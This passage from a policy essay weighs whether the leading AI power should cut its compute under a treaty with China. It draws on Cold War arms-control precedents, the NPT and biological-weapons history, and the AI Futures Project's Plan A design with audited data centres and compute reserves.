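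Both sides eliminated all the missiles covered, so the Soviet Union, which had more, destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, a ratio of a little over two to one. The ratio was probably higher for warheads. The Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organisation, lists 654 SS-20s among the Soviet missiles. If each SS-20 counts as three warheads and every other missile on either side as one, the Soviet Union gave up nearly four times as many warheads as the United States.

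The bargain made sense for Moscow because of geography. Soviet missiles of this range threatened America's allies, while the American missiles in western Europe could hit the Soviet Union itself. Gorbachev gave up more missiles to remove a specific danger to his own country. He also gave up little that he could not replace, because the treaty did not cover longer-range missiles or those launched from ships and aircraft, and some of these could strike the same European targets.

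The Soviet Union conceded at least as much on inspection as on numbers. It had long resisted letting foreign inspectors onto its territory. But by July 1987 it had accepted in principle that the two sides would exchange data, inspect each other's missile sites and watch the missiles being destroyed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. American inspectors observed the elimination of all 1,846 Soviet missiles, and Soviet inspectors went to the United States to watch the elimination of 846 American ones, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Both countries finished on schedule in May 1991.

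The treaty lasted three decades. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspectors had thoroughly verified the destruction of the old missiles, but routine inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last one was destroyed. No inspectors were in place to check for new missiles when the alleged violation began. An AI treaty would face that problem from its first day, because factories are constantly making new chips.

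### Gorbachev's unilateral cuts

A year after the missile treaty, Gorbachev gave up a large number of conventional weapons without asking for anything in return. In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years (Gorbachev, 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*). It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and reduce its forces in those countries by 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks.

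Observers disagreed about how much Gorbachev's cuts would weaken the Soviet military. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Soviet forces numbered almost 5.1 million and that the country was running short of recruits. The cut of about a tenth would still leave the Soviet Union with more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and it might fall on construction brigades. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* pointed out that the six tank divisions being cut were more than 40% of those stationed in eastern Europe, and that tank divisions were what NATO feared most in a surprise attack. The second assessment seems better because it measures the forces that could have attacked.

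Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that Gorbachev was under economic strain. He told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that "we spend over twice as much as the US on military needs". He did not want the figures published because he feared they would discredit his whole foreign policy, and he kept the size of the planned cuts from the full Politburo. He hoped the cuts would build trust and lead quickly to a treaty with the incoming US president, George H. W. Bush, to halve long-range nuclear weapons.

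The United States was slow to respond to Gorbachev's speech. Two weeks before it, American intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would hold out for mutual cuts, and Bush's advisers remained suspicious afterwards. Bush told Gorbachev he would need time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought the speech was mostly rhetoric and worried that good feelings would weaken Western resolve. The United States did not sign the nuclear treaty until 1991. Bush also withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons that year. The Archive blames the delay on American hardliners who misjudged Gorbachev.

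The speech had more effect on the public. Italian ministers complained to an American envoy that voters no longer saw much of a Soviet threat and that defence budgets were becoming hard to defend. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had urged him to provide for the officers who would lose their posts, but the government never fully did so, and the Archive links the resulting anger in the army to the attempted coup of August 1991. The episode suggests that a leader in AI would take a risk by giving up chips first and hoping for gratitude. A government that mistrusts the leader may see a large concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, and have no reason to hurry to respond.

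### Equal ceilings for tanks

Negotiations on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe began in March 1989, and 22 countries signed it on 19 November 1990. It set the same ceilings for NATO and for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* gives the declared holdings and required cuts:

| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO held | NATO cut | Warsaw Pact held | Warsaw Pact cut |
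|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | none | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | none | 1,701 | none |

Altogether, the Warsaw Pact had to give up 34,665 items, or 31% of what it declared, and NATO had to give up 12,914, or 15%. Even these figures overstate NATO's sacrifice, because most of its cuts fell on equipment it inherited from East Germany when Germany reunified.

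Before it signed, the Soviet Union made its own cut smaller by moving more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. If the treaty had counted them, the eastern alliance would have had to give up roughly 90,000 items instead of 35,000. Soviet commanders also reassigned tanks and artillery to coastal defence and naval infantry units and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told Bush that the Soviet declaration listed 20,000 to 40,000 fewer items than they had expected. Soviet diplomats replied that their government had announced the withdrawals a month earlier.

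The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow promised to count the naval equipment and to destroy at least 14,500 of the items it had moved. NATO inspectors had the right to attend any destruction west of the Urals, but NATO could monitor destruction further east only by satellite. A cap that counted chips by location would give states the same incentive to move them outside the area it covered.

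Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and eight successor states had to divide its weapons and obligations. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, declared no weapons for destruction. Even so, the former Soviet states reduced their holdings of treaty-limited equipment from 71,080 items in July 1992 to 39,581 three years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States cut or withdrew 63% of its own treaty-limited equipment in Europe over the same period.

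This is the weakest of the treaties as a precedent for a confident leader. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* describes such an outcome as inconceivable had the Cold War not been almost over. The Soviet economy was failing, and communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe. Moscow no longer planned to hold the region by force, so the tanks that had guaranteed its control there had lost much of their purpose.

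The Soviet Union did not expect to fall behind any single neighbour, either. The Heritage Foundation's critical paper *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* calculated that the Soviet Union would keep 13,500 tanks in Europe, compared with 5,000 for Germany, 1,350 for France and about 1,000 for Britain. The ceilings were equal only between alliances. An AI treaty that set equal totals for two groups of countries could likewise leave the United States with far more chips than any other member.

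### How far chips resemble ships, missiles and tanks

Battleships, tanks and missiles cost their owners money every year, so governments could present the cuts as savings. American voters in 1921 wanted lower taxes, and both Katō and Gorbachev thought their countries were spending more on weapons than they could afford. AI chips, however, earn money, and the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would lose customers along with their chips. The budget argument that greatly helped the naval treaty would therefore count against an AI treaty that scrapped working hardware.

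A common limit on new data centres might still help with chips that companies have not bought yet. Some companies are probably building partly because their competitors are, and a limit would spare all of them that expense. Like Hughes's half-built battleships, a half-built data centre has already cost its owner a good deal, but giving it up would not deprive anyone of a service they use now.

Chips also go out of date within a few years, much sooner than warships. Hughes's plan stopped all construction of capital ships for ten years, and then let a country start replacing a ship only when it was 17 years old. World chip capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If the leader's stock was growing at that rate, and it scrapped 80% of its chips but went on buying as before, it would be back at its original level in a little over seven months. A treaty on chips would therefore depend far more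 on halting the supply of new chips than on scrapping existing ones.

The leader could try to avoid scrapping chips by halting purchases and letting old ones wear out, but that would be slow. If a chip works for five years, then at the same growth rate about 85% of the stock would still be running three years after purchases stopped, because so much of it would have been new at that point. The remaining chips would also hold their value better than chips do now, because chips lose value mainly when better ones come onto the market, and a freeze would prevent that.

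Owners of capped chips would have a strong reason to get more out of them. Under the naval treaty, the United States and Japan rebuilt their old battleships, and by the early 1930s many American officers considered their fleet superior to Britain's, although the two countries had the same tonnage limit. With chips, much of the improvement would come from software and better training methods, which inspectors would find harder to detect than the rebuilding of a battleship.

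In their 1921 proposal, Harding and Hughes set no limit on naval aircraft because navies could easily convert commercial planes. Within twenty years, aircraft had replaced the battleship as the main weapon at sea. Of the weapons discussed in 1921, aircraft are the most like AI chips, but chips are even easier to convert. The same chip can serve a bank's customers in the morning and help train a forbidden model in the afternoon, so a treaty that exempted civilian chips would exempt nearly all of them.

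Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing. Under the missile treaty, they could count missiles and watch them being destroyed, which required access but very little new technology. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between countries to explore how China and the United States could check each other's AI commitments. They discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

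More chips also help a country develop better AI, whereas having more battleships did not help a country design better ones. A leader that gives up chips may therefore lose future progress as well as present capacity. But this also makes its chips more alarming to the rival, so a cut should be worth more to the rival than the scrapping of an old battleship was. Moscow accepted unequal numbers in 1987 because it could see exactly which American missiles would be destroyed. Washington will need something similarly definite in return for accepting unequal numbers of chips, such as an inspected halt to Chinese training runs above an agreed size, because a general promise of stability would be much harder to weigh against the loss of a data centre.

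The United States today is more like the United States of 1921 than the Soviet Union of 1988. It is rich and building faster than anyone else, and nothing forces it to stop. The nearest equivalent to Hughes's offer would be to cancel planned American data centres in exchange for a limit on China's chip production. In the least favourable of Rhodium Group's forecasts, the American advantage in compute shrinks to 3 to 1 by 2030. A treaty that stopped construction on both sides at 5 to 1 would cancel far more American chips than Chinese ones, but leave the United States with a larger lead than in that forecast. Japan accepted a similar deal because it was running out of money and wanted American bases kept away from its shores. China would accept only if it found the AI race about as unaffordable, or got something it wanted as much as Japan wanted the limit on bases.

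## Does restraint by the leader persuade other states to join?

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave many chips uncovered. If 18% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are in other countries, as the location estimates imply, those countries have 3.6 million, nearly twice as many as are in China. Together, these chips could finish the forbidden training run from the earlier breakout example in about 81 days. Other countries also control much of what inspectors would need to watch, including TSMC's factories in Taiwan, the Southeast Asian data centres that Chinese firms rent, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

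The leader has a practical reason to care whether other governments think a treaty is fair, because those that do are more likely to sign it, let inspectors in, share customs records and vote to punish a violator. Governments may do none of this if the treaty asks them to forgo advanced AI while the leader keeps most of its own. Supporters of deeper American cuts hope other governments will help if the strongest party gives up the most. Nuclear diplomats have argued for decades about whether this works.

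### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before 1967. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

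This bargain binds the non-nuclear members more firmly than the nuclear powers. Inspectors check the non-nuclear members, but Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline, warhead limit or penalty. It also applies to all parties alike, so it doesn't specify which nuclear power should cut its arsenal first.

China has long said that the superpowers should cut their nuclear arsenals first. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in disarmament if the United States and the Soviet Union halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. It later dropped the demand that they cut by half. In the 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office wrote that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities"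 and should make "drastic and substantive" cuts. It said the other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

China told the NPT's review conference that further cuts by the largest powers would create those conditions, again without giving a number (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)*). Washington had proposed talks among several nuclear powers. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the ministry's arms control department, called the proposal an attempt to shift American responsibility onto others (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo*). The American delegation replied that Article VI binds all five nuclear powers and criticised China's build-up, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

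This record should worry an American negotiator. The United States and Russia have each cut their stockpiles by more than 80% since 1982, but China has still not joined them in negotiated reductions. By outside estimates, its own arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to about 600. In China's defence, the two superpowers met only part of its 1982 condition for joining, because both kept modernising their weapons, and China did stop testing in 1996. But a state that promises to join after "drastic" cuts can always say the cuts are too small.

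### What the same principle would require for chips

The white paper applies the principle of special responsibility to nuclear arsenals, but on military AI it calls only for all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible.

If China did extend the principle to chips, only the United States would have a duty to go first. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and China still declines to negotiate over its own. The ratio for chips located in the two countries is about seven to one. By the same standard, a small American cut would not persuade China to negotiate. Even halving the American stock might not be enough, since it would leave a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

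A treaty could instead take a larger share of chips from countries that have more, as a progressive income tax does with income. For example, each country could keep its first million H100-equivalents, half of anything between 1 and 5 million, and a tenth of anything above that.

| Country | H100-equivalents before | H100-equivalents after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 3.9 million | 73% |
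| China | 2 million | 1.5 million | 25% |
| A country with a small stock | 300,000 | 300,000 | none |

The United States would make about 95% of the two countries' combined cut, but China would have to cut too. That might matter to governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's, which have reason to see both countries as privileged. The rule's weakness is that, unless it counts chips by owner, it rewards spreading them among friendly countries, each of which has its own exemption for a million chips.

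### Equality and access in China's AI diplomacy

When Chinese officials talk about equality in AI, they mostly mean a right to develop it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in October that every country has a right to the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). A month earlier Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources, as Global Times reported in *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). The white paper also opposes "deliberately created" technological barriers, and calls for people to keep control of AI weapons and take ultimate responsibility for them.

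In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Iran, Vietnam and three others signed two weeks later. Xi Jinping said at a conference the day after the founding that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website.

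China has an interest in this message, since American export controls target it and it wants customers for its own AI. But the message appeals to countries whose help a treaty would need. A country with few chips gains nothing directly when the United States scraps some. It might be safer from a disaster, but it might care more about getting AI of its own. A freeze on the world's chip supply would conflict with the right that Guo described, no matter how much the United States gave up. American cuts would probably have to come with other terms, such as the grace periods and funds that some treaties offer poorer members.

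Who runs the inspections would also matter. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an academic commentary, explains why Beijing is wary of buying even the American chips that Washington has approved for sale. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, and Washington takes a share of the revenue, so buying them could amount to recognising American authority over the rules. Beijing would have the same objection to a treaty whose inspectors answered to Washington, even if the United States had made the deepest cuts.

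### Does disarmament bring cooperation?

The linkage hypothesis is the idea that disarmament by nuclear powers helps stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) tried to identify every argument for and against it. He sorted the arguments under five headings (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology) and compared their logic, but did not run a statistical test.

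Disarmament by nuclear states could slow the spread of nuclear weapons directly, if one country's weapons prompt another to build its own. Indian leaders, for example, often cite China's bomb as a reason for India's. Disarmament could also help indirectly, if states that feel cheated by a lack of it refuse to help enforce the rules against proliferation. Some critics expect no effect, because regional rivalries drive the spread of nuclear weapons. Others expect disarmament to backfire, because allies that doubted American protection might want their own bomb.

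Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but he called the likely effect "modest" in his 2013 summary of the study, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. He thought unfairness was the strongest reason to expect any link. The nuclear powers were asking other states to accept stricter inspections without having kept their side of the bargain, and people who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when it would benefit them.

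He also argued that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to policies that show whether a government means to keep them forever. He thought they would take American ratification of the nuclear test ban as an especially strong signal. If governments judge AI restraint the same way, halting the largest American training runs might impress them more than scrapping old chips.

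Knopf inferred that some link probably exists because neither side's arguments hold in every case. This reasoning makes a link plausible but gives little indication of its size, since the cases where it exists could be few or unimportant.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the hypothesis with data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that arsenal size affected whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. It was also unrelated to whether states gave others sensitive nuclear assistance and to how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. This is good evidence that a smaller arsenal alone does not persuade other states. It is weaker evidence against Knopf, who had already argued that other states look mainly at policies. Because the American arsenal has only one size in any year,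 its effect is also hard to separate from everything else that changed during and after the Cold War.

Critics of linkage can also point out, as New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* does, that proliferation problems got worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank. Reif (2013) replies that non-nuclear states would hardly have agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm. He also cites a bipartisan American commission that in 2009 doubted that unilateral cuts would sway Iran or North Korea. But the commission warned that other countries might show less restraint, or give less help, if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps. Its distinction seems right for AI too. Restraint is less likely to change a determined rival's mind than to win over the countries that could help detect or punish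 that rival's cheating.

States may join more because of pressure than because of the leader's example. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the NPT's membership to American diplomacy, offers of nuclear assistance and threats. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022), a review of the book, describes how Cuba joined after an American official accused it in 2002 of having a biological weapons programme. Egypt still refuses a stricter inspection agreement despite American efforts. If Gibbons is right, a leader that cut its chips would still have to work hard to recruit other countries, and it might have less to offer them or threaten them with.

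The NPT's recent troubles do not settle the question. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three broke down over regional disputes. In 2026 the obstacle was Iran. Flatoff and Kimball also report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. China took part even though it insists that the largest powers go first.

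### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other states to do the same. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon was giving up biological weapons, which the military could do without. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, so the United States had more to gain by discouraging them than by perfecting them. The public was also uneasy, because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from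 nerve gas, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Nixon's decision to renounce American biological weapons helped produce a treaty banning them. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. Nixon endorsed the British approach when he renounced the American weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. More than 180 states have since joined.

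The convention provides no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban on weapons that were easy to hide. Because the United States had already decided to destroy its own weapons, it had little left to offer in exchange for access to Soviet laboratories.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior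 Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

The United States gave up its biological weapons, but the people running the Soviet programme did not believe it had. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had thought the United States was cheating too until he visited its former weapons sites in 1991.

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, American nuclear weapons still deterred a biological attack, even if he was wrong about Moscow. A leader that gave up most of its AI chips might have no comparable protection if its rival secretly built far more capable AI. Its example might persuade dozens of states to sign an agreement, but the leader would need inspectors to find out whether they complied.

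The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 placed the heaviest burden on the states with the most weapons but opened every member to inspection, including at ordinary chemical plants. Russia and the United States had by far the most to destroy, and finished in 2017 and 2023. China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to a white paper from its State Council Information Office. In the same paper, China insists that transparency about nuclear weapons be voluntary but calls for a binding verification system for biological weapons, a draft of which the United States rejected in 2001. China thus seems readier to accept foreign inspectors when a treaty bans a weapon for everyone than when the inspectors would reveal how far behind it is. Equal rules did not guarantee compliance, as Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the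 treaty in 2013. But the treaty's investigators traced several attacks to Syria's air force within a few years, whereas outsiders needed more than a decade to establish what caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

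## What could the leader be given in return?

In return for most of its AI chips, a leader could reasonably ask for something more definite than the goodwill of other governments, such as insurance against the treaty's collapse, permission to go on selling AI services, or trade concessions from its rival. Each of these requires someone to give something up, and some of the promises are much easier to take back than others.

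The most detailed current design for such a bargain is Plan A, the central scenario of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026). In it, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029 that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Audited data centres

Under Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. Every chip then goes to a licensed data centre, where the other side's auditors can check what it is doing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. AI companies keep training models at these sites and selling them, but the models must stay below a capability ceiling that both countries raise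 at the same pace.

The AI Futures Project's estimate that the search could find 98.5% of existing chips seems optimistic. Only 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be missing, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China (though Beijing could declare those). Astral Codex Ten also infers that auditors would see at least 98.5% of China's chips, but this doesn't follow, because the missing chips could be concentrated in China. Plan A puts China's share of the world's compute before the deal at about 8%, so if all the missing chips were Chinese, they would be nearly a fifth of China's stock.

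The plan accounts for some cheating. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would have so little compute that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan aims to finish its work by about 2040.

### A reserve for the day the deal fails

Plan A also gives each side power over the other's chips. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other. A side that detects a violation can withhold the messages and destroy the buildings without attacking the violator's homeland. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a sceptic who cannot imagine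 Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms. Zvi thinks getting voters to accept them would not be especially hard if the economics worked.

Each country also keeps a compute reserve, switched off and out of the other's reach. Forethought reports how Plan A divides the active chips and the reserve in 2040:

| | Share of reserve (same as before the deal) | Share of active compute in 2040 | Growth in the country's compute |
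|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

The last column combines the shares with Forethought's figure of roughly 10,000-fold growth in world compute during the 2030s. The United States ends up with thousands of times more compute than it had when it signed, but a much smaller share of the total. Of the 45 percentage points it loses, 33 go to other countries, many of which might be American allies, and only 12 to China.

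The reserve compensates the leader for this loss of share. While the deal holds, the ratio of Chinese to American compute is 20 to 35, or about 1 to 2. If the deal fails and both sides destroy each other's active chips, only the reserves remain, and the ratio becomes 8 to 80, or 1 to 10. The American advantage in research speed would then rise from about 1.5 times to five times, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects research.

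But the reserve helps the leader only if the active chips are destroyed. A reserve the size of the pre-deal stock would be about a ten-thousandth of the active compute in 2040, so switching it on would barely change the ratio. To restore even a 5-to-1 advantage with the active chips still running, the total reserve would have to be about 1.6 times all the active compute in the world, and no country would leave that many chips idle.

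Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the destruction. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own and restart the race with a tenth of America's compute. If it left everything standing, it would race with more than half of America's compute. Retaliating would also do enormous economic damage, because China would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding. The reserve therefore protects the leader but makes the rival's threat less believable, which gives the leader less reason to comply.

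The United States has the opposite temptation, because destroying both sides' active chips would restore its tenfold advantage. A future president might accuse China of cheating to bring this about. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, led to a discussion of similar abuses, such as China triggering the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, or an unstable American president triggering it for no good reason. The essay's main criticism is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. One of the scenario's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than what exists now, and that they would welcome a better one.

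Despite these problems, the great advantage of a reserve as compensation is that the rival cannot take it back. The leader holds the chips from the first day and needs nobody's cooperation to switch them on.

### Does the plan give China too much?

Forethought's other objection is that Plan A brings China close to the United States in compute and, by making all AI research public, in algorithms. If the deal broke down and a race began with the active chips intact, China would be far better placed to win than it is today. If the two sides destroyed the chips, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but keep the published algorithms and, most likely, the latest chip technology. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese advantage would lead to a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk, but would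 like a version that better preserves the current balance.

It is harder to compensate the leader for losing its algorithmic lead than for losing compute, because a government can store chips and switch them on later but cannot take back published research.

The critical essay also questions whether China would want the deal at all. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A country that confident might not accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid falling behind. The scenario's writer conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more. The writer argued that, in general, the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead.

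This reply makes Forethought's objection harder to answer, though it was not addressed to Forethought. If China needs the deal more, it should be willing to sign for less than Plan A offers. Rhodium Group forecasts that, without a treaty, the United States will still have 3 to 17 times as much compute as China in 2030. Under Plan A, that advantage would fall below 2 to 1 by 2040. If the United States instead kept 50% of the active compute and China got 10%, the American advantage would be 5 to 1, and China's compute would still grow about 12,500-fold. Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to reject any deal that makes second place permanent, so it might refuse this one. Even so, American negotiators would have little reason to start from Plan A's figures.

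The terms that apply after a collapse matter a great deal, because a collapse is quite likely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the scenario's writers give the scenario only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. A leader that signed would therefore have almost even odds of needing its reserve.

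### Exemptions for civilian use

The easiest concession to offer the leader is permission to keep using AI for ordinary purposes. Some exemptions carry almost no risk. Plan A, for example, mainly regulates AI chips and leaves phones and laptops alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which even the Chinese government could not enlist in secret. The largest successful training run spread over scattered machines used AI chips and still reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

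An exemption for AI chips that serve customers would be worth far more. It would formally apply to everyone, but American companies would gain the most because they own most of the world's AI compute. The rival would have to accept a greater risk of breakout. In the earlier example, a leader limited to 2 million H100-equivalents would need about 146 days to finish a forbidden training run. If it also kept 8 million for serving customers and could switch them all to training, it would need about 29 days. The exemption is safe only if inspectors and governments can detect the switch and stop it within a month, or if the chips or their wiring make the switch slow.

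Customers could also lose privacy, because inspectors who can check what a chip is doing may be able to read what people type. According to the critical essay, Plan A allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that guarantee not to keep users' data. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. The writer who replied said the plan would still work with much more private computing.

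The rival could not easily cancel an exemption for civilian use, since the leader would have the chips and the customers. It is more likely that the leader would abuse the exemption by stretching the definition of civilian use, much as Soviet commanders moved tanks into the naval infantry to avoid treaty limits.

### Stricter inspection of the rival

The leader could accept a lower ceiling in exchange for more inspections in the rival's territory. It has reason to want them, because smuggled chips are the obvious ones for a rival to hide. Epoch AI found that indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the amount China bought legally or made itself.

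Better inspection can partly replace chips. In the earlier example, the leader kept 1.66 million H100-equivalents as protection against 660,000 hidden ones. If extra searches could establish that no more than 100,000 were hidden, the leader could manage with 1.1 million and give up the other 560,000.

The rival would give up secrecy, and would also lose status if the treaty named it as the party that needed watching. A neutral rule might be more acceptable. For instance, the number of surprise inspections in a country could depend on how many chips sold there had no known owner. China would probably face more inspections at first, but it could reduce the number by producing ownership records.

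Inspectors' access to a rival's chip sites is worth something to the leader even if it doesn't last, provided it begins before the leader has made most of its cuts. A government can expel inspectors overnight, as North Korea did in 2002, but they would still know where they found the chips, and the leader would take the expulsion as a warning to restart its own work.

### Concessions on other subjects

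Issue linkage means trading a concession on one subject for a concession on another. It suits the United States and China because each depends on things the other controls. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. The G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, and the two sides are level in AI models.

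China could offer secure supplies of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. American carmakers and arms manufacturers would benefit, while the cloud companies would still bear the loss of the chips. China would lose little income, because it would still sell the metals, but it would give up a means of pressure that it has found very useful.

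China could also restrict rare earth exports again at any time. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign car factories had stopped work for lack of magnets. In October it announced wider controls, which it suspended a month later for one year as part of a truce with Washington. A leader that scrapped its chips in return for rare earths would lose the chips permanently, but the supply could end in a day. China could reduce this problem by delivering several years' worth in advance for an American stockpile.

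A leader that destroyed chips in return for benefits its rival could later withdraw would take the same risk Iran took in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled thousands of centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. The United States restored the sanctions in 2018, and Iran had to rebuild. Putting the chips in a reserve would be safer, because the leader could reclaim them about as fast as the rival could cancel its side of the bargain.

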